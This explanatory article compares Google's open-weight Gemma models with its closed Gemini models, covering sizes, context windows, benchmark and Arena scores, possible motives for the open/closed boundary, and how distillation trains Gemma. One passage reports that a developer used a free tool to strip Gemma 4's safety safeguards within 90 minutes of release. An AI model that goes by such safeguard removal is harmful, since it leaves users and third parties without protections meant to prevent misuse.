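# Where Google draws the line between open Gemma models and closed Gemini models

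## Open weights, closed services and the possible reasons for keeping a model closed

Google develops two families of large language models, AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The Gemini models, which date from December 2023, run Google's chatbot and many of its other products, and outside developers pay to use them. The Gemma models followed in February 2024. They are smaller, and anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Google DeepMind leads the work on both families. When Google announced the first Gemma release in *Gemma*, it described the models as built from the same research and technology as Gemini, and it has used nearly the same words for later generations. Google could release either family for download, but it releases only Gemma.

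### Parameters, tokens and Arena scores

A language model consists mostly of its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. "27B" in a model's name means it has 27 billion of them. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes up two bytes, so the weights of a 12B model need 24 gigabytes of memory. Developers can reduce that by quantization, which stores each number less precisely. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12B model needs 7.65 gigabytes at roughly four bits per parameter.

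A dense model uses all its parameters at every step. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called "experts", and uses only a few at each step. Gemma 4, the current generation, has a large model of each kind. The 31B model is dense. The other, 26B A4B, has 128 experts and uses eight at a time, plus one that always runs, so only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters are active at once. According to Google DeepMind's model card, it runs at close to the speed of a 4B model. This design saves computation but not memory, because any expert may be needed at the next step and all of them must stay loaded. The 26B model still takes 52 gigabytes, compared with 64 for the dense one.

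Google counts parameters differently again for its phone models. The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective" parameters, the ones that must sit in fast memory. E2B has 5.1 billion parameters in total, but Google gives its effective size as 2.3 billion because more than half are in lookup tables, which the model reads without computing on them.

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the number of tokens that a model can take in at once. A window of 8,192 tokens holds a long magazine article, and a window of a million holds all of *War and Peace*. Images also take up space in the window, and Gemma 4 uses between 70 and 1,120 tokens for each one, depending on how much detail the user wants. A longer context needs more memory, about 1.1 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens in the 31B model.

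The usual measure for comparing open and closed models is the Arena score, from the site formerly called LMSYS Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings modelled on the Elo system from chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated *A* should beat a model rated *B* in a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)). On 19 June 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 1508, and Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd with 1451. With a 57-point gap, the higher-rated model should win about 58 votes in 100. Arena scores measure which answers people like. They are a poor guide to whether a model can finish a week's programming work, and they don't measure whether it is dangerous.

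### What publishing the weights changes

A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. TechTarget's *What is Gemma?* calls the family open source, as many journalists do. Google DeepMind's documentation uses the term "open-weight", which is more exact because Google describes Gemma's training data only in outline. The licence determines what users may lawfully do with the weights, and Google has changed Gemma's licence over time.

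A closed model's weights stay on the developer's computers. Customers use the model through a product such as a chatbot, or through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets their software send requests and receive answers. Every request therefore goes through the developer's computers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards that act while the model is in use, monitoring after launch and enforcement against accounts. Google can also withdraw a closed model. On 1 June 2026 it shut down the Gemini 2.0 Flash models and told developers to move to newer ones. When it retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, it automatically sent requests for that model to its successor, 3.6 Flash, and customers who preferred the old model could not keep it.

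A company loses all of this control once users download the model. Google's April 2026 launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, advertises phone models that run "completely offline", so users' requests and the model's answers need never reach Google. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. The Bulgarian institute INSAIT made a Bulgarian-language model from Gemma this way, and Google worked with Yale University on a version for cell biology. A company can sell fine-tuning of a closed model, but the resulting model stays on the company's machines and under its rules.

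The same freedom lets people remove a model's safeguards. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a free tool for doing this, says he stripped them from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

The Gemma Team commits to "monitoring downstream model usage", but it is hard to see how Google could do this for a copy on a private machine. Google can look at the variants people post in public and the abuse that others report, but it cannot see the use itself and has no account to suspend.

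Google also cannot undo a release. If it took the files off the download sites, every existing copy would still work, and any one of them would be enough to put the model back into circulation. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that downloads of Gemma had passed one billion by August 2026. The number of people who downloaded it is lower, since one developer's automated systems may fetch the same file many times.

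A developer needs to know more about a model's risks before publishing its weights than before offering it as a closed service. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability that testing missed, the developer can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. If the model is open, the ability stays available, and someone may find a better way to draw it out years later. The Gemma Team says that it shares models "only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks", but this standard doesn't cover risks that nobody foresaw. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish the weights later, so doubt of any kind gives it a reason to wait.

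Google also hosts an open model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, on its own cloud, so customers can use it through an API, as they can with Gemini. Unlike Gemini, it can also be downloaded, so customers who leave Google's cloud can keep running it elsewhere.

### The two families side by side

The table compares each Gemma generation with a Gemini model that Google offered at the time. It omits Gemini model sizes because Google has not published them. Context windows are rounded and given in thousands (K) or millions (M) of tokens.

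| Gemma generation | Release | Largest size | Inputs | Longest context window | Gemini at the time | Gemini's inputs | Gemini's context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21 February 2024 | 7B | Text | 8K | 1.5 Pro (preview; 1.0 on general sale) | Text, images, audio, video | 128K (1M experimental) |
| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024 | 27B | Text | 8K | 1.5 Pro | Text, images, audio, video | 1M (as announced in May 2024) |
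| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 27B | Text, images | 128K | 2.0 Flash | Text, images, audio, video | 1M |
| Gemma 3n | 26 June 2025 | E4B (8B in total) | Text, images, audio, video | 32K | 2.5 Pro | Text, images, audio, video | 1M |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | 31B | Text, images; audio in some sizes | 256K | 3.1 Pro (preview) | Text, images, audio, video | 1M |

The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro come from TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers*, which reported that the million-token window was experimental when Google introduced the model in February 2024. For the next two rows, Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* and *Gemini 2.5 Pro* both give a limit of 1,048,576 tokens.

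Some rows omit differences between models of the same generation. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1B parameters, reads only text and has a shorter context window than the others. Google also advertised short video for Gemma 3, and Gemma 4 handles video as a series of still frames. In Gemma 4, E2B, E4B and a 12B model for laptops accept audio, but the two largest models do not. Lacombe and Martins (2026) presented the 12B model in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* on 3 June, two months after the rest.

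The closed family has since advanced by a generation. Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on 10 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Gemma 4 is still the newest open generation.

### Four possible reasons for the boundary

Google might keep a model closed because it could help someone cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or making a weapon. The company's published policy on such risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, defines levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Many of the safeguards Google applies to Gemini work only while it controls the servers, so a model that needs them is poorly suited to open release. If danger determined which models stay closed, Google could release any model below those levels and would withhold those that reach them, whatever their size. But the policy would not give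 Google a reason to release harmless models, so keeping one closed would not prove the policy insincere. It would mean that Google had some reason other than danger for keeping that model closed.

A more ordinary motive is protecting revenue. Google charges for Gemini, and an open model of the same quality would let customers run it on their own hardware, or let a rival cloud company host it and undercut Google's price. If so, Google would keep closed any model good enough to replace a paid Gemini. The threshold may be the cheapest Gemini on sale rather than the best, since a free model would take that one's customers first. This threshold should rise as the paid models improve, allowing Google to give away abilities it used to sell. Google might also open a model but leave out a feature that customers pay for, such as the million-token context window. It might still keep a retired flagship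 closed, because an open version could compete with the cheapest current model.

Google may also leave larger models out of the Gemma family because it makes Gemma for people who own one graphics card, a laptop or a phone. 9to5Google (2025) quotes the company calling Gemma 3 the "world's best single-accelerator model" (an accelerator is a chip that specialises in AI computation). Google says that the full 16-bit weights of the largest Gemma 4 models fit on one Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

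If this explanation is right, Gemma models are limited in size but not in ability. At two bytes per parameter, an 80-gigabyte chip can hold at most 40 billion parameters, and fewer once the context takes up some of the memory. All of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters count toward that limit, not just the active ones. Quantization raises the limit considerably. Gemma 4 31B takes 19.2 gigabytes when quantized, and at that rate the same chip could hold a model of well over 100 billion parameters. The limit also depends on whom a company chooses to serve. A company can publish a model that needs a whole rack of chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done with one of 1.6 trillion parameters.

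Law could matter if a legal duty begins at some measurable point and Google prefers to keep its open models below that point. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, has a threshold based on the computation used in training. That computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a small model with a very long training run could use as much as a larger one with a short run. If Google is avoiding such a threshold, the limit on its open models should be just below it, whatever their size in memory. A limit that Google already observed before anyone had proposed the law must have another cause.

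These reasons can operate together, which makes them hard to tell apart. A bigger model is usually more capable, so it is more likely to be dangerous and to compete with a paid product. It is also harder to fit on one chip and usually takes more computation to train. Any of the four reasons could therefore lead Google to open small models and close large ones, so that pattern is not evidence for one reason over another. Cases in which size and the other properties don't go together are more useful. If Google withholds a model small enough for a phone, hardware cannot be the reason. If it leaves a harmless feature that needs little computation out of an open model, commercial interest is a better explanation than danger.

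When several limits apply to the size of Gemma models, only the lowest can be seen from the models Google releases. Suppose Google limits Gemma to 40 billion parameters so that it fits on ordinary machines, and would otherwise limit it to 100 billion to protect Gemini's revenue. The released models would then reveal only the hardware limit, but the commercial limit would start to matter once ordinary machines had enough memory to run models above that size.

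## Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, text-only models of 2 to 27 billion parameters

Google started the Gemma family on 21 February 2024 with two models, 2B and 7B, which despite their names have 2.5 billion and 8.5 billion parameters. Google trained the 2B model on 3 trillion tokens and the 7B model on 6 trillion, mainly English text from web pages, mathematics and code. Both have a context window of 8,192 tokens. Google states in the technical report that, unlike Gemini, the models handle only text and were not trained for top performance in languages other than English.

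### What Gemma 1 took from Gemini

Gemma's architecture and training recipes follow Gemini's. As with Gemini, Google filtered harmful text out of the training data, gave the models more high-quality data towards the end of training, and then tuned the chat versions with human ratings.

Gemma also uses part of Gemini's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Google designed the tokenizer for many languages, so its vocabulary has 256,000 entries, and the table that stores them takes up a fifth of the 2B model's parameters. That is a lot for a model trained mainly on English, but it helped outside developers restore some of the multilingual ability that Gemma lacked. They fine-tuned Gemma into Navarasa, a model for 15 Indian languages, and the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) partly credits the tokenizer.

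Google published each model in two versions, one only pretrained and one also tuned to follow instructions. Researchers often want the pretrained version, but Google offered Gemini customers only tuned models. Google also released code for running and fine-tuning Gemma. According to Fast Company Middle East, it withheld the pretraining data and code.

Google called the release of Gemma 1 irreversible and said it might stagger later releases as abilities advanced. It expected the model to have a "negligible effect" on overall AI risk because people already had access to more capable systems. That argument would apply to any model weaker than those already available, so it doesn't explain why Google stopped at 8.5 billion parameters.

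### The Gemini models of February 2024

Gemini 1.0, the first generation, came in three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano. The Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023) describes models that take in text, images, audio and video and can produce text and images. Their context window was 32,768 tokens, four times Gemma's.

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with an experimental context window of one million tokens, six days before Gemma. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that a window of that size could hold an hour of video and that Google had tested up to 10 million tokens in research. In one test, the model was given a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who studied the same material. Gemma could not do this because the manual would not fit in its window of 8,192 tokens.

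Nano, which Google built for phones, is the only Gemini 1.0 model with a published size. Nano-1 has 1.8 billion parameters and Nano-2 has 3.25 billion. Kahn (2024), in *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*, wrote that both Gemma models were larger than Nano, but Gemma 2B is larger than Nano-1 and smaller than Nano-2. Google kept some models closed that were smaller than ones it released openly, so size alone did not decide which family a model joined.

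The next table compares the two families on three tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, MATH consists of school competition problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Google mostly tested Gemma with the same methods as Gemini, so the scores are roughly comparable.

| Model | Weights | Parameters | MMLU | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano-1 | Closed | 1.8B | 45.9% | 13.5% | 34.8% |
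| Gemma 2B | Open | 2.5B | 42.3% | 11.8% | 35.2% |
| Gemini Nano-2 | Closed | 3.25B | 55.8% | 22.8% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 7B | Open | 8.5B | 64.3% | 24.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Closed | Unpublished | 71.8% | 32.6% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Closed | Unpublished | 83.7% | 53.2% | 83.6% |

Gemma 2B has about 40% more parameters than Nano-1 but did worse on two of the three tests. One likely reason is that Google distilled Nano from larger Gemini models but did not use distillation to pretrain Gemma until the second generation. Gemma 7B, which has more than twice as many parameters as Nano-2, beat it on all three tests but trailed Pro on all three.

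### Gemma 2: a larger model with the same abilities

Google released Gemma 2 in 9B and 27B sizes on 27 June 2024. A 2B model followed on 31 July, as The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launches 2B parameter Gemma 2 model* (2024) reported. The largest Gemma 2 model has 27.2 billion parameters, a little over three times the 8.5 billion in the largest Gemma 1 model, although the names 7B and 27B imply an almost fourfold increase.

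The Gemma Team trained the 27B Gemma 2 model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. It distilled the two smaller models from a larger one, using 8 trillion tokens for the 9B and 2 trillion for the 2B. As with Gemma 1, the data was mainly English, the models handled only text, and the context window was 8,192 tokens.

Google chose Gemma 2's top size, 27 billion parameters, to suit particular hardware. Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, told reporters in May that the company had "picked it intentionally" so that the model would run on Nvidia's chips or on a single machine with Google's own TPU chips, VentureBeat reported. Velloso and Woodward (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*, added that developers had asked for a bigger model that was still easy to use. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 54 gigabytes, so they fit on an 80-gigabyte chip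 with room to spare. This calculation is consistent with the reason Google gave before the release, and together they are good evidence that hardware determined the model's size.

Context windows were growing much faster in the closed Gemini models. On the day Gemma 2 came out, Google gave all developers access to a two-million-token window in Gemini 1.5 Pro (Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2*). That window was about 250 times as long as Gemma's. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model introduced in May, had a million-token window and accepted images, audio and video.

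On text, Gemma 2 27B caught up with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a closed model from the previous winter, but remained well behind Ultra. Google's launch post, *Gemma 2 is now available to researchers and developers*, compared the 27B model's performance to what only proprietary models could deliver "as recently as December", and Google's own test results support this. The model scored 75.2% on MMLU and 42.3% on MATH, ahead of Pro on both, and its 74.9% on BIG-Bench Hard was practically the same as Pro's score.

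A later independent measure gives a similar result. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and its *Gemma 2 27B* lists the model at 122, compared with 117 for a closed Google model from December 2023 and 123 for one from May 2024.

### Gemma 2 and Gemini on the Arena

The Gemma 2 report also contains Arena scores from the summer of 2024. They are now only of historical interest, and only the differences between them are meaningful. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

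| Model | Weights | Arena score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024 version) | Closed | 1261 | 1258–1263 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024 version) | Closed | 1227 | 1224–1230 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Open | 1218 | 1215–1222 |
| Bard with Gemini Pro (January 2024) | Closed | 1208 | 1201–1213 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open | 1187 | 1182–1190 |
| Gemini Pro through the API | Closed | 1131 | 1128–1135 |
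| Gemma 2 2B | Open | 1126 | 1116–1136 |

Bard was Google's name for its chatbot until early 2024. This version entered the Arena in January in second place, behind OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024) cautioned that the ranking rested on only about 3,000 votes. Five months later, Google was giving away a Gemma model that scored 10 points higher than Bard, a small lead that means Gemma should win about 51 of every 100 votes between the two.

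Bard could also search the internet, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT finally has competition* pointed out, while a downloaded Gemma answers from its weights alone. The Gemini Pro that developers used through the API could not search the internet and scored 77 points lower than Bard. Internet access may not account for the whole difference, because Bard also ran a newer version of Gemini Pro. Gemma 2 27B should win about 62 votes in 100 against the API model, and even the 2B model, which is small enough for a phone, was level with it.

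These scores are imperfect evidence. The Gemma Team trained its chat models on prompts, though not answers, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations named after the organisation that ran the Arena. This gave Gemma practice on the kind of requests Arena visitors type, and may have raised its score more than its general ability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) objects more broadly that some companies could test models privately on the Arena and received more of its data than others. Bard and Gemma may also have had few or no direct contests. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site changes how often it draws each model as it adds new models and retires old ones, so the scale compares many pairs only through shared opponents. Still, the benchmark results point the same way as the votes.

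The votes also did not measure most of what Google had withheld. Voters compared written answers, so Gemini's ability to understand a video or search a long document did not count. Gemma 2 had caught up with an older Gemini product only in text conversation.

The version of Bard that Gemma passed, from January, was free to use, so Gemma did not directly undercut a paid model. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the cheaper of the two 1.5 models, was still 9 points ahead of Gemma. This would be consistent with Google keeping Gemma below its cheapest current Gemini model for commercial reasons. But the same scores could also arise if models that fit on one chip were about half a year behind larger ones, and Google had said it chose the 27B size to suit the hardware.

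Other companies were already publishing much larger models. On 2 July, Willison (2024) noted in *gemma-2-27b-it-llamafile* that Gemma 2 27B ranked 12th overall on the Arena, the highest of any open-weights model. By the time the Gemma Team compiled its scores, four larger open models had overtaken Gemma 2 27B. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, scored 1262, level with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Keeping 1.5 Pro closed therefore no longer kept conversation of that quality from the public, although few people own the hardware to run a model with 405 billion parameters.

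### Limits on inputs and context as well as size

Both generations of Gemma differed from Gemini in size, context length and the kinds of input they accepted. Hardware is a good explanation for Gemma's small size but a poor one for its lack of image input. In the Gemini Team's tests, Nano-1 correctly answered 62.5% of questions about text in photographs. Nano-1 is smaller than any Gemma model of 2024, so a model of Gemma's size could clearly have handled images. Google was slow to use this ability in its own products. Nano on phones took only text until Google announced image input in May 2024, according to *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* (Hassabis, 2024).

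Danger doesn't convincingly explain why these Gemma models were text-only either, because Google published the weights of PaliGemma in the same month. *Introducing PaliGemma, Gemma 2, and an Upgraded Responsible AI Toolkit* (Warkentin, Zhai and Peran, 2024) presented PaliGemma as a model for developers to fine-tune. It joins an open vision model to a Gemma language model, and it can caption pictures and short videos, answer questions about images and locate objects in them. Google was therefore willing to release image understanding as a specialised component, but it had not yet released a general assistant that could interpret images.

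Google may have kept Gemma text-only to protect sales of its proprietary models. Tris Warkentin, a product director at Google DeepMind, told Kahn that developers often combined open and proprietary models, and turned to the expensive proprietary ones only for extra abilities such as writing about what an image shows. Gemma lacked that ability. Google hoped that these customers would run both kinds of model on its cloud. But Warkentin was describing how developers behaved, and did not say that Google had left images out to protect sales. A text-only model is also simpler to build, which may have been reason enough for a new family.

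Hardware explains part of the context limit. As a model runs, it stores numbers for each token in its window at every layer. Gemma 2 saves memory by limiting half its layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The dimensions that the Gemma Team published for the 27B model imply that, at two bytes per number, a full window of 8,192 tokens needs about 2.3 gigabytes. A million tokens would need about 190 gigabytes, far more than one chip can hold. But a window of 32,768 tokens, the size of Gemini 1.0's, would need only about 7 gigabytes, and the 27B model would still have fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip with almost 20 gigabytes to spare.

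Memory therefore rules out running Gemma 2 with a million-token context on one chip, but it does not explain why Google stopped at 8,192 tokens. Google knew how to train on longer texts, because it had trained Gemini 1.0 on sequences four times as long the year before. But longer texts make training cost more, and Google may have decided that a free model was not worth the extra expense.

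## Training the open models on a larger model's predictions

Google saved computation by not training Gemma 2 on long texts, but it used extra computation for distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to match the predictions of a larger one (the teacher). Distillation lets a developer improve a model without adding parameters and use a closed model to help train an open one.

### How distillation works

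In ordinary pretraining, a language model predicts each token in existing text from the ones before it, by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Its penalty, or loss, for each prediction is −log P_student(*x*), where *x* is the token that actually came next, so the loss depends only on the probability the model gave that token.

In distillation, the teacher reads the same text and produces its own probabilities for the next token. The student then minimises

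−Σ P_teacher(*x*) log P_student(*x*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the formula that the Gemma Team gives in *Gemma 2*. The classical version of the method, which dates from 2015, adds the ordinary loss to a term for the distance between student and teacher, as Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, explain. The Gemma 2 formula keeps only the teacher's part.

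Suppose a text begins "She poured the tea into the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "cup", "mug" and "sink". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The next token in the text is "cup", so the ordinary loss, with natural logarithms, is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The distillation loss is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.94.

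The two losses have different minimums, so the higher figure doesn't mean the student is doing worse. The ordinary loss would fall to zero if the student were certain of "cup". The distillation loss cannot fall below 0.90, its value when the student copies the teacher exactly, so training can lower it by only another 0.04.

The extra terms change what the student learns from the sentence. Training pushes the score behind each probability up or down. In distillation, the push is proportional to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which follows from the gradient in *Distillation with Errors* (Zhang and Li, 2026). Ordinary training follows the same rule, but treats the token in the text as having a probability of 1 and all others as having a probability of 0.

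| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push in ordinary training | Push in distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| mug | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| sink | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes "mug" down more than "sink", even though "mug" is a good continuation, because the next word in this text was "cup". Distillation leaves the probability of "mug" unchanged and moves probability from "sink" to "cup". Ordinary training would eventually have the same effect over many such sentences. If 60% of them continued with "cup", 30% with "mug" and 10% with "sink", its pushes would average out to exactly the figures in the last column. With a teacher, the student gets that average from one sentence.

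Fang and colleagues make the same point with a picture of a cat. The label only identifies the animal as a cat, but a teacher model's prediction of 72% cat, 20% fox, 6% dog and 2% rabbit also shows which other animals the picture resembles. They add that such targets vary less from example to example than single labels do, which makes learning steadier. The benefit depends on the teacher's probabilities being about right. According to research they review, the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the one that most often picks the right answer.

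### The Gemma 2 experiments

The Gemma Team turned to distillation because small models were gaining less and less from longer training. The team noted that the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by less than 1 or 2%. A larger teacher model's probabilities contain more information per token than the text alone, so the team used them to simulate training on more text than was available.

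To measure the effect of distillation, the team trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once using a 7B model's predictions. The model trained from scratch averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the distilled one averaged 67.7.

The team also compared smaller student models by their perplexity on text held back from training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens.

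| Student's size | Trained from scratch | Distilled from a 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 |
| 400M | 19 | 17 |
| 1B | 17 | 15 |

The distilled 400M model did as well as a 1B model trained from scratch. The gain from distillation persisted as the students grew from 1/35 to 1/7 of the teacher's size.

These comparisons keep the number of tokens equal but not the amount of computation, because distillation also requires running the teacher. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes six. Running a 27B teacher and training a 9B student would then each take about 54 billion operations per token, so distillation would double the computation. A fairer test would give the model trained from scratch twice as much text. That model would probably still score lower, since the gap of 7.4 points is large and the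 team had found that longer training helped little.

The finished models are weaker evidence for the benefit of distillation than the experiments are. Gemma 2 2B averaged 50.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for Gemma 1 2B, even though it trained on a third fewer tokens. The Gemma Team credits distillation, but it also changed the architecture between generations, whereas the 500-billion-token experiment isolates the effect of the teacher.

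### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Google trained the largest Gemma 2 model from scratch, but it distilled all four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1B to 27B. The vocabulary has about 262,000 entries and the 27B model trained on 14 trillion tokens, so a full set of the teacher's predictions would contain about 3.7 quintillion numbers. Instead of using all of them, the Gemma Team sampled 256 of the teacher's token scores at each position, about one in a thousand, and picked likely tokens more often than unlikely ones, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). It set the teacher's probability for every other token to zero and scaled up the probabilities of the sampled tokens so that they added up to one. If the sample in the tea example contained only "cup" and "mug", their probabilities would become 0.67 and 0.33.

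Later research suggests that a student can learn well from a small sample of the vocabulary at each position. Zhang and Li trained students of 0.6B to 4B parameters, calculating gradients for at most 16 tokens per position. Average scores on seven benchmarks stayed within 0.2 points of those from the full vocabulary, and training took 10 to 16% less time. Their sampling rule, unlike Google's, gives the same gradients on average as the full calculation.

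After pretraining, Google distilled the Gemma 3 models a second time, from a large teacher that could already follow instructions. *Introducing Gemma 3*, Google's guide for developers (Sanseviero and Schmid, 2025), lists this as one of four parts of the tuning. The other three use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer, correct mathematics and code that runs. The Gemma Team credits the new recipe with large gains in mathematics and conversation, but those gains come from all four parts together.

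Google also uses distillation to make its quantized models. After quantizing a finished Gemma 3 model, it trains the result for about 5,000 more steps to match the original's probabilities. Anyone could do the same, because the teacher here is an open model.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives much less detail. It describes both pretraining and tuning as "similar" to Gemma 3's, apart from the new thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google most likely used distillation again, since it was central to Gemma 3's training, but the report mentions neither distillation nor a teacher. The Gemma Team says that E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B. A better teacher could be part of the reason, but so could the thinking mode, especially in mathematics and programming.

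### The teacher's identity

In the Gemma 2 report, the Gemma Team mentions the size of the 9B model's teacher only in passing, when explaining that it paired a 7B teacher with a 2B student because the ratio was close to its "target distillation from 27B to 9B". The most likely teacher is Gemma 2 27B, the only model of that generation that Google trained from scratch. If so, the 9B model learned from a teacher that Google published on the same day, and its pretraining did not depend on a closed model's predictions. But the team does not say this outright, and Google may have had another model of that size.

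Google tuned the chat versions of Gemma 2 on sample answers that came mostly from "the teacher, that is a larger model". The Gemma models also generated their own answers, and Google trained them to match the teacher's predictions on that text. This training can correct mistakes the Gemma models make, some of which might never appear in the teacher's answers. Google describes a single recipe for all the sizes. If it used that recipe for the 27B model too, the teacher was larger than any Gemma model.

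During reinforcement learning, the team scored the students' answers with another large model, a reward model "an order of magnitude larger" than the model in training. For Gemma 2 27B, that implies roughly 270 billion parameters, many times more than any Gemma model Google has published. Even if the 9B model's first teacher was open, unreleased Google models probably shaped the final product.

The evidence for a larger teacher is clearer for Gemma 3. Sanseviero and Schmid write that its tuning used distillation "from a larger instruct model", and no Gemma model was larger than the 27B student. The pretraining teacher was probably also larger than 27B, because distilling from a model no better than the student would have helped little, but the Gemma Team does not give its size.

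Neither the Gemma 2 report nor the Gemma 3 report names the teacher, and Sanseviero and Schmid do not name it either. Several details would fit a Gemini model:

- The formula compares probabilities token by token, so in its simplest form the teacher and student must share a vocabulary. Gemma 2 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini, Gemma 3 the same as Gemini 2.0, and Gemma 4 the same as Gemini 2.5.
- The Gemma Team describes Gemma 3 as co-designed with the Gemini models.
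- In all three generations, the team removed "mistaken self-identification data" from the tuning examples. This would catch answers in which a teacher gave its own name, though it would also catch text from other companies' chatbots.

All of this would equally fit an internal model that Google built as a teacher and never sold.

Google's publicity does not settle whether Gemma models were trained on Gemini's predictions, though it is often taken to. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Gemma 3*, Farabet and Warkentin (2025) repeat Google's usual phrase about shared research and technology, this time referring to Gemini 2.0. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* similarly links Gemma 4 to the technology behind Gemini 3. Shared technology could mean an architecture, a tokenizer or a method of filtering data. Google used almost the same phrase for Gemma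 1, which it pretrained without distillation, so the phrase alone does not imply that Gemini was the teacher.

Google comes closer to a direct statement in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemma 4, a form dated 31 July that it published under the EU's AI Act. The company says it relied on the "externally available Gemini 3 family of models" to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model. It says it may also have used fine-tuned versions of internal models.

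Training on text generated by Gemini is a looser kind of distillation, because the student receives Gemini's output tokens but not the probabilities Gemini assigned to the alternatives. A model could learn from both Gemini's text and another teacher's probabilities.

The sentence may also be standard wording. Google evidently did not write it for Gemma 4 alone, because the company's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, dated 2 July, contains it word for word. Taken literally, the sentence there means that Gemini 3 models helped to train Gemini 3 models, which is possible because later members of the family, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, could have learned from earlier ones. The form is reasonable evidence that Gemini 3's output went into Gemma 4, but weak evidence about whose probabilities, if any, Gemma 4 learned to match.

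| Generation | Sizes distilled in pretraining | Teacher in pretraining | Teacher in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 9B | Unnamed; probably 27B for the 9B model | Unnamed; larger than the student |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Unnamed; size not given | Unnamed; larger than the student |
| Gemma 4 | Not stated; probably all | Not stated | Not stated; Gemini 3 supplied synthetic data |

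### How close a student can come to its teacher

Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, a guide for customers, warns that a student's quality is "directly bound by the quality of the teacher's output". This is strictly true of the Gemma 2 formula. Its loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfect student would copy the teacher's errors too. In the classical version, the real next token also counts, so the student can surpass the teacher. Reinforcement learning could also let a student surpass its teacher on tasks with checkable answers. When Google rewards Gemma 3 for solving a mathematics problem or writing code that runs, the reward does not depend on what the teacher would have answered.

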